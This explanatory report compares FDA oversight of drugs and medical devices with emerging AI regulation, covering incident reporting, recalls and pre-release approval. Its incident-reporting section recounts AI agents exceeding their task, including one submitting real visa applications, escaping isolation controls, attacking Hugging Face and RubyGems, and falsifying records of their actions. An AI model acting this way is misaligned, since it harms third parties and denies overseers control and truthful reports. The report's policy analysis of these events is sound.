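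The FDA's usual limit on the chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial is 2.5 per cent. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the limit that would minimise the total harm to health from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. It uses US data on the burden of disease to weigh these errors for 25 leading causes of death. The best limit was 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual one, and a stricter 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

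*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the study, explains why. On a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death, it rates the severity of pancreatic cancer at 0.71 and of prostate cancer at 0.05, given the treatments already available. It rates the side effects of a useless drug at 0.07 for both. By the formula above, the FDA should approve a pancreatic cancer drug if its chance of working is above 9 per cent, but a prostate cancer drug only if its chance is above 58 per cent. The best trial for pancreatic cancer is also smaller, with 1,027 patients in each group compared with 2,414 for prostate cancer, because a larger trial takes longer and delays a drug that patients urgently need.

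The calculation is strong evidence that one limit cannot suit every disease, but its exact percentages are less reliable. The model starts from even odds that a drug works, assigns the same side effects to every useless drug, and counts only health, not money. It also assumes that the limit doesn't affect which drugs companies develop. If a quarter of useless pancreatic cancer drugs could pass, companies would have a reason to test more of them, and doctors would have trouble telling the few good drugs from the rest.

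### Peltzman's criticism of the 1962 law

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case that the FDA is too cautious. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 each year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used a model of drug introductions, based on the size of the market before 1962, to predict about 41 a year afterwards, and he blamed the 1962 law for the whole shortfall.

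Having fewer new drugs would do no harm if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman tested this by comparing demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later. If doctors had been buying worthless drugs because of false claims, demand should have fallen as they learned better, but it barely did. According to Seidman's summary, consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

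The comparison over time is the weaker part. Introductions of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributes that drop to market conditions, using a model based on only 15 years of data. A comparison with Britain provides a partial check. In 1960–61, slightly more new drugs reached the market in the United States than in Britain, but in 1966–71 only about half as many did. Economists later found that research productivity had fallen in Britain too, though by less, so the law probably explains only part of the American decline.

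The test of demand assumes that doctors learn from experience which drugs do not work, but Seidman doubts they can. The FDA's review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 also found far more waste than this test did. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman could answer that a count of products is a poor measure of how much people spent on them. He also reports that using expert opinions of the drugs instead of market demand did not change the conclusion.

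The article also does not cover safety. Peltzman covered it in a separate study, which compared the cost of an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the cost of delaying major advances. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative, since nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented.

Recent evidence supports Peltzman's broader point that delay can be very harmful. *Peltzman Revisited* found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. In a pandemic, each month of delay causes many deaths, so the case for speed was far stronger than for an ordinary new drug.

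### Do industry fees bend decisions?

The FDA needs more reviewers to review drugs faster, and since 1992 drug companies have paid for many of them. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, and fees cover roughly two thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. The fees sped up reviews. The US Government Accountability Office found that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

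A company pays a fee when it applies, whatever the FDA decides, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving a product. But companies could influence the agency through the way the fee programme is renewed. The law authorising the fees expires every five years, next on 30 September 2027, and the FDA negotiates its commitments with the industry before Congress votes on renewal. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* describes the proposed commitments for 2028 to 2032. The AI Now Institute also objects that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees.

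The best evidence concerns the deadlines that came with the fees. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs just before its deadlines, and that those drugs were more likely to cause safety problems later. FDA researchers disputed the data, and a corrected analysis found a smaller effect. Another study that year estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Both findings can be true because hurried reviewers may make more mistakes while patients still benefit from getting good drugs sooner. Neither finding shows that reviewers favour companies because they pay, and tight deadlines could cause the same mistakes at an agency funded entirely by taxpayers.

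The FDA's close contact with companies may be a greater risk than the fees they pay. In 2021 the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although none of its 11 outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit sufficient. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisers. But patient groups had also pressed hard for approval, so it is difficult to say whose influence affected the decision. RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* reports the same problem in research on FDA decisions generally.

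## How the FDA monitors products after approval, and the AI counterpart

When the FDA approves a drug, it has usually seen results from no more than a few thousand patients. Millions may then take the drug, including people whom trials tend to leave out, such as pregnant women and patients with several illnesses. Some harms therefore become known only after the drug is on sale.

### Why trials miss rare harms

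Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it. Each patient escapes with probability 1 − p, so a trial of n patients will show no case with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after such a trial, statisticians usually set this probability at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If none of n patients experiences a particular harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound, p, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

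A trial of 3,000 patients with no liver failure cannot rule out a rate as high as about one in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 2,000, the trial would have a 22 per cent chance of showing no cases, and 10 million users would suffer 5,000. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 patients with no cases.

The rule works for harms that hardly ever happen without the drug. Heart attacks happen without it too, so researchers have to show that they are more common among patients who take it. Suppose 1 per cent of patients would have a heart attack during a trial and the drug raises this to 1.5 per cent. With 1,500 patients in each group, researchers would expect about 15 heart attacks in the group not taking the drug and 22 or 23 in the group taking it. Chance alone often produces a gap that large, and a conventional statistical test would detect the harm less than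 a quarter of the time.

### Adverse event reports and their limits

The oldest way to find such harms is to collect reports. A drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected adverse event must tell the FDA within 15 days, whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible. "Serious" covers death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. Doctors and patients can also report events voluntarily.

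The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, and its staff search them for unusual patterns. If 4 per cent of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1 per cent for other drugs, reviewers have a reason to look closer. But the reports can't show how often people who take the drug develop liver failure, because nobody knows how many took it without trouble, and most harms go unreported. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94 per cent of adverse reactions never reached the reporting system. Publicity can also sharply increase the number of reports about a drug that is no more dangerous than before.

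Reports are best at revealing rare, striking events that doctors readily connect with a medicine, and poor at revealing an increase in common ones, as the case of the painkiller Vioxx showed.

### Vioxx and the powers that followed

The FDA approved Merck's Vioxx in 1999. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found heart attacks in 0.4 per cent of those taking it and 0.1 per cent of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. The FDA had to negotiate any new warning with the company, and the label did not change until April 2002.

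The answer came from a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of those on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies risks measured in trials to everyone who took the drug. Even a much smaller figure would far exceed the toll of the 1937 elixir.

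In 2007 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over drugs already on sale. The agency can now require a safety study after approval, where before it often had to rely on a company's promise. It can also order a label change when new evidence of harm appears, and restrict who prescribes, dispenses or receives a drug. The FDA had already used such restrictions in 1998, when it approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, but only under a programme that required registered prescribers, contraception and pregnancy tests.

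The same law required the FDA to build a system, now called Sentinel, for searching medical records. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the searches the FDA sends them, and return the totals. The agency can then compare how often a harm occurs among people who took one drug and among similar people who took another.

An early test of this approach concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. The FDA soon received many reports of serious bleeding. But insurance records showed that new users of dabigatran were treated in hospital for bleeding less often than new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had probably stopped reporting bleeding caused by warfarin because they expected it. The comparison was imperfect because doctors choose which patients get the newer drug. A later FDA study of older patients found more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran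 than with warfarin, but fewer strokes and deaths.

### Recall and withdrawal

A recall removes particular stock from sale, often one contaminated batch, while a withdrawal of approval ends the legal sale of the product. The FDA can order companies to recall dangerous medical devices, vaccines and other biological products, and, since 2018, controlled drugs such as opioids. For most other medicines it can only request a recall.

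Companies nearly always agree, partly because the FDA can warn the public, ask a court to seize the stock, or start proceedings to withdraw approval. Withdrawing approval is slow because the company can demand a hearing. The health secretary can suspend a drug at once if it poses an imminent hazard, as happened to the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

According to the AI Now Institute, the FDA is significantly less able to act once a product is on the market, and its record of acting successfully is significantly worse. An approved product stays on sale during any dispute over it, and patients and doctors may not want to lose it.

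### The record after approval

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. The agency or the company later took a safety action on 71 of them, or 32 per cent. Companies withdrew three, and the other actions were new prominent warnings or public alerts. Half of the first actions came more than four years after approval. Medicines approved close to a review deadline had almost twice the rate of later safety problems, which supports Carpenter's disputed finding about hurried reviews.

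The count shows that approval leaves much more about a drug's safety unknown than patients may assume. It includes only the harms that someone noticed. A new warning does not prove that the original approval was a mistake, because a drug with a newly discovered risk can still be worth taking.

Companies often finish late the studies that the FDA requires after approval. Moore and Furberg (2014) examined the drugs approved in 2008 and found that five years later, companies had met 26 of 85 follow-up commitments. Some of the remaining studies were not yet due, but doctors were prescribing the drugs without their results.

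Delay matters most for accelerated approval, a route the FDA has used since 1992 for serious diseases. The agency approves a drug based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company promises a further trial to confirm that benefit. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the company contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report progress every six months and gives the agency a quicker procedure for withdrawal.

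### Who must report AI incidents

AI law has started with reporting requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Developers design their own safety practices, and the government checks what they disclose. This is similar to the FDA's interest in information, but SB 53 does not give the government a veto like the FDA's.

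The deadlines below come from the California text on CounselStack, the New York text published by the State Senate, and the EU's documents. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally starts at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Developers can follow its voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
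| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A new state office | 72 hours after establishing, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay |
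| EU Code of Practice | Providers that have signed it | The AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Both American laws also require a developer to alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new office will be in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has passed a similar law. A federal bill proposed in 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would override the reporting rules of all three states, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

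California also lets members of the public report incidents, according to the bill text published by Sidley. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature will receive a yearly summary, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The federal government has also moved towards requiring developers to report incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. None were processed. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing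 a process. The detailed federal practices published the same month are voluntary.

### What counts as harm

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested two of these regimes. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents got around the controls isolating them from the internet and from each other, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some falsified the records of what they had done. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold.

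The reason is SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and accompanying recommendations explain that three of the definition's four categories require physical harm to have already happened. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. The catastrophic category requires about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer can always argue that it does not. A drug company, by contrast, does not have to decide whether its product caused a death before reporting it.

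The EU's definition does not fit the case much better. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use and never adapted it to general-purpose models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, and the incident at Hugging Face damaged none. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

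The Act may also not cover a model that its developer has never put on the European market. An internal OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, though a model that OpenAI released that month was also involved. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. The EU therefore learned of the larger incident at Hugging Face partly because OpenAI chose to interpret an unclear reporting duty broadly.

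As of July 2025, AI incidents had no agreed definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper's working definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. LawAI would base reporting on events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, instead of on the developer's judgement of risk.

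A broad duty to report would bring in more trivial reports, as the FDA's two million a year suggest. But AI regulators currently receive too few reports, and there are few enough frontier developers for officials to follow up. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that after the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked state agencies for a wider definition that would cover loss of control.

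Officials would also need the power to follow up on reports. A report under SB 53 consists of the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. The law doesn't authorize the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a second report, and the office cannot pass a report to another developer whose models might fail in the same way. The FDA can require a new study and put the result on the label of every drug in the same class. LawAI wants California to be able to compel records and testimony and to send confidential warnings to other developers. GovAI proposes independent investigations of the most serious cases and testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

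### Rates and witnesses

Even a complete set of reports would be hard to interpret without knowing how much people use each model, because ten incidents in a thousand tasks call for a different response than ten in a billion. Officials could not work out this rate from the items in an SB 53 report.

The rule of three shows why the number of uses matters. If an agent has 10,000 chances to leave its test environment and never does, the upper bound on its escape rate is 3 in 10,000. If customers then give the agent a million comparable tasks a day, the test result is still consistent with up to 300 escapes a day. Running an automated test costs much less than enrolling a patient in a trial, so the developer could run ten million tests and lower the bound to about one escape every three days. But the rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Agents that cooperate do not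 fail independently, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and attackers search for the rare requests that get past the safeguards.

The number of uses is easier to obtain for models that run on the developer's servers than for drugs, because the company already records requests, while the FDA has to estimate drug use from insurance claims. Regulators could require companies to report incidents per million tasks, but they would first have to decide whether a short question and a week of independent work each count as one task. Nobody can count the uses of open-weight models.

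Medicine also has professionals who see the harm and know what the patient took. In the United States, hospitals must report deaths that a medical device may have caused. AI has no equivalent of the hospital. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies that their agents had attacked. Hugging Face had security staff who could examine the intrusion, but a small business might never learn that its attacker was an AI agent, or whose agent it was. GovAI therefore also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.

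### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it faster than any drug company can remove a drug from pharmacies, as happened with two models in June 2026. Governments are beginning to claim the power to order such withdrawals. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In November 2026, California's government recommended that developers prepare verified ways to shut down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendation is not yet law.

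These orders would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A recall would still reduce ordinary use, because websites can delete the files and law-abiding companies would probably stop using them. It would have the least effect on people who want the model for an attack, since they can rename the file, remove its safeguards and share it privately. Unlike stocks of a withdrawn drug, which run out or expire, a model file can also be copied indefinitely.

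Monitoring and recall change how much evidence a regulator should want before release. By the formula for drug approval, a product whose possible harm is nine times its possible benefit should have a 90 per cent chance of being good. If the harm would build up steadily over ten years, but monitoring would catch it and a recall would stop it after one, the expected harm falls by nine tenths, to 0.9 times the benefit, and the required probability falls to about 47 per cent. For an open-weight model, which can't be recalled, it stays at 90 per cent. It also stays at 90 per cent for a hosted model if the harm is a single catastrophe soon after release, because monitoring would come too late.

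A developer could get some of the benefit of monitoring by offering a model only through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. A million tasks without a serious incident would put the upper bound on the incident rate at 3 in a million for that kind of use. The developer would learn much less about what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so it would have to test a version without them before publishing.

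## What FDA review of medical AI has shown

The FDA has authorised devices that contain AI since 1995, so people who want an FDA for AI can cite its record on medical AI as well as on drugs. It had authorised more than 1,500 of these devices by September 2026, according to MedTech Dive. Most analyse X-rays and other medical images for a stated purpose, such as marking a possible fracture for a radiologist to check.

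### Three devices tested on patients' health

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looks for public evidence that these devices make patients healthier. It covers every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Software collected the trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, and reviewers checked them by hand. A second search, of the medical paper database PubMed, combined device names with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission".

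Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from a planned start, though the analysis's table lists four of the 34 as retrospective. Twelve devices had posted results and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Only three had trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness, hospital readmission or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for such outcomes. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

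The other devices may still have been tested, because the search could have missed trials that began after clearance, unregistered studies and tests that companies did not publish. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared by the end of 2023 and found some details of a study for 53 per cent. Where the method of collecting data was clear, more than four fifths of the studies were retrospective, and only six devices had a randomised trial. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 69 per cent of orthopaedic devices had a retrospective clinical analysis, 9 per cent had a formal trial and 23 per cent had no clinical testing.

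The usual evidence is that the software gave correct answers on old records. But a correct answer helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it and that action improves the patient's health.

### Equivalence to an older device

About 96 per cent of the 691 AI devices reached the market through 510(k), the route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Only three went through PMA, the strictest route for devices. When Hinton asked for FDA-style approval, he described the billion-dollar process for a new drug, which hardly any medical AI has gone through. A law giving an AI regulator "FDA-style" powers could produce either kind of review, depending on which route it copied.

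Similarity is reasonable evidence for some physical devices, since two catheters with the same shape and material will probably behave alike. But a trained model's behaviour depends on its training data. Two models with the same purpose, design and average accuracy can miss different cancers because one was trained mostly on images of younger women or from one brand of scanner. Only tests of the new model on suitable patients would reveal this.

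In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) argues that substantial equivalence is fundamentally incompatible with machine learning. Even ordinary software can fail when a company moves it from one machine to another. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 killed several patients with overdoses. Kim attributes the overdoses to software reused from an earlier machine without a full check for incompatibilities.

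The FDA can require performance tests within 510(k), but these tests are often small. Among the 691 devices, the median study had 300 participants when the maker reported a number. Suppose 150 of the 300 have a disease and the model detects 135 of them, or 90 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 84 to 94 per cent. If 20 of the 150 are over 80 years old and the model detects 18, the interval for that age group runs from about 70 to 97 per cent, so a serious weakness in older patients could easily go unnoticed. The public record includes demographic details for only 31 of the 691 devices, so reviewers and doctors often cannot use it to check who took part.

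Kim suggests regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a separate centre for it. Abulibdeh and colleagues would require tests on varied past data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance and, afterwards, a trial of at least 2,000 that measures patients' health.

### Whether low-risk devices need outcome trials

Many of these devices may not need such a trial. If software measures the angle of a bone on an X-ray, a doctor can check the answer, so a test of accuracy seems enough, as it is for a thermometer.

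Outcome trials can also be impractically large. Suppose that 1 per cent of patients die within a year and that a device would reduce this to 0.9 per cent. A trial would need almost 150,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. In a 2,000-patient trial split evenly, the expected deaths would be ten in one group and nine in the other. By the time a large trial ended, the maker might have replaced the version under test.

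The analysis of 1,357 devices does not show how far this defence extends, because it did not sort the devices by risk or compare them with devices without AI, which often have little evidence behind them too. An earlier study cited in the analysis linked 6 per cent of 950 AI devices to recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. More testing might have caught some of those faults, though a software recall may involve only a corrective update.

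The defence is weaker for software that is supposed to improve doctors' decisions. In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer system for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, and American clinics adopted the technology widely. Lehman and colleagues (2015) later compared about 500,000 mammograms read with such software and 130,000 read without it, and found that the software did not improve radiologists' accuracy. Researchers could find this problem without counting deaths, but only by observing doctors using the product.

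### Updates approved in advance

Software makers change their products constantly, whereas a drug remains the same molecule while it is on sale. A device maker normally needs a new 510(k) clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the device's intended use. Repeating the review for every improvement would discourage useful updates.

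The FDA allows for updates to medical AI through the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the original device. If a later update follows the plan, the maker can release it without a new submission. Plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress authorised them in 2022.

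UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, has such a plan. A doctor sets the rules for a patient's insulin, the patient reports blood sugar readings, and the app calculates the next dose from those rules. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists five categories of change that the plan permits.

The plan lists new languages as a permitted change, so the company could add Spanish without asking the FDA again. It would translate the instructions and run its automated tests, all of which must pass. Clinical experts would review the result and, if the risk warranted it, the company would study how patients used the new version. It would then record the evidence, notify users and release the update.

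Suppose the company wants a trained model to choose the dose instead of the doctor's rules. Under the plan, every update must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose, and must leave the core clinical decisions unchanged. Letting a model choose the dose would break the second condition even if its answers were always consistent. A wrong dose of insulin can kill, so the company would need a new clearance. The FDA might also refuse to accept an older insulin calculator as the predicate, because using a trained model to choose the dose raises different questions of safety. Under the clearance letter from FDA (2025), the product would be illegal to sell if the company released the change without the required submission.

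The plan allows UpDoc to make substantive changes, including changing the maximum dose a doctor can set and adding doses calculated from meals. The FDA could accept these in advance because the calculation has a right answer, which engineers can compare with the software's output. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a model that answers in free text.

### The first language model that talks to patients

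UpDoc also uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to talk with patients. The company announced the clearance in June 2026 and called the app the first FDA-cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the language model handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm determines the dose.

The evidence for the app was modest. The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company submitted software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator that takes glucose readings entered by hand or sent from a linked meter.

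It is unclear whether the FDA considers this a generative AI device. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised one. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. These statements could be consistent with the company's claim if the FDA sees the dose calculator as the device and the chat as a way of entering data. The FDA's decision summary refers to a "Conversation Service" but never to a language model.

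The fixed algorithm prevents the language model from inventing a dose, but the model can still mishear a number. If a patient says that their blood sugar is 115 and the app records 150, the algorithm may raise a dose that should have stayed the same. The clearance is evidence that the FDA can accept a language model with a tightly limited job, but it reveals much less about how the agency would judge a model that gives its own medical advice.

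### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on that harder case in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper rather than a policy or draft guidance. The law firm Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away.

The FDA is considering a competency test for generative AI medical devices, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, because such a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test a representative sample. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas for benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including recognising an emergency, indicating uncertainty and staying within the stated purpose when a user tries to manipulate the device. A device that sent everyone to hospital would do badly, because the test would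 count needless alarms as well as missed emergencies.

The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could use past patient records, run the device alongside real care while hiding its answers from staff, hire actors to play patients, or have clinicians judge real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which the FDA says may not be necessary for every device.

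After release, the maker could repeat the benchmarks, watch for declining performance and have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for this monitoring. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly supports the exchange because a study before release tests only one version on one group of patients. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. Lenz also objects that the FDA's paper does not discuss how makers should work out the requirements behind a pass mark.

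Replacing early evidence with later monitoring would move work from before sale, when the FDA can simply refuse a product, to after sale, when it has acted less successfully. Follow-up studies of drugs are already often late. Monitoring would be a better substitute for early evidence if a maker lost permission to sell whenever it failed to report results. Without a penalty of this kind, patients would bear the added uncertainty and might never get the promised data. The agency is already trying a version of this exchange in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts participants from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

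Another difficulty is that many medical products will run on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may change without asking the device maker. A product could pass its tests and later run on a different model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises device makers to review whether their contracts cover model versions, notice of updates and audits. It adds that change control plans may not suit these updates well, because nobody can fully specify the updates in advance. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options under consideration range from keeping internal records of a change to getting FDA authorisation before making it.

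The FDA also proposes letting model developers voluntarily submit a confidential file on training data, known failures and planned updates, which device makers could refer to in their own applications. The paper concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information, and a voluntary file would do little to increase that incentive.

### The limits of intended use

A stated use makes the FDA's job manageable. If a maker says its software looks for strokes in adults' brain scans, reviewers know which patients belong in the test and which errors matter. They can also tell when the maker starts selling the software for something else.

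The same principle leaves much medical use of AI outside the agency's reach. The FDA regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which depends largely on what the maker intends it to do. Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, for healthy living unrelated to disease, and for some kinds of advice to doctors. General-purpose chatbots are also currently outside FDA oversight, although many people ask them medical questions. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health.

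*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that, under the approach in the discussion paper, reviewers would examine "the final user-facing device". The FDA would not approve a general-purpose model inside the device by itself. Reviewers could find that a diabetes app handles insulin questions safely without learning whether its model can write malware.

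Companies also choose their products with the boundary in mind. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that many companies are sticking to administrative work until the rules are clearer. The FDA's discussion paper would make the boundary a little harder to evade for products that count as devices, because reviewers would consider what a conversation leads the patient to do, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not turn an instruction into information.

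## What approval of AI models before release would involve

An agency that approved frontier models would first have to decide which dangers to look for, because these models lack the stated use that guides reviewers of a medical device. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a full approval procedure and borrows most of its steps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. *Safe Before Sale*, a 2023 discussion paper by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, starts from the FDA instead. Both papers call for developers to notify a regulator before large training runs and to carry the burden of proving safety.

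### One model from plan to release

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy about 87,000 H100s for 100 days. Under Salvador's scheme, any model above a high compute threshold needs a training authorisation before the run begins. The company describes the model, gives a timetable, forecasts how the model's abilities will grow, and lets the regulator verify its safety and security measures. This is stricter than the FDA's rule for a first human trial, which can start if the agency raises no objection within 30 days.

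During training, the company saves intermediate versions of the model and tests them. Suppose it forecast that the halfway version would solve 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, but that version solves 45 per cent. The forecasting method has failed, so the company's estimate for the finished model is probably wrong too. The regulator could require better protection of the model's weights before training continues.

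In the same months, the regulator writes a "certification basis", which lists every requirement for legal release, and the company writes a certification plan, which sets out experiments to show that it meets each requirement. As in a drug trial, agreeing on the tests in advance prevents the company from picking whichever ones its model happens to pass.

A regulator might require that the model not make it much easier for amateurs to work with dangerous pathogens. To test this, the company could recruit volunteers without biological training, give half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and set both groups a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. If 10 per cent succeed without the model, a trial with about 200 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent. The company could afford a trial of that size, but one success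 could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so much smaller risks matter too. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the company would need about 23,500 people in each group.

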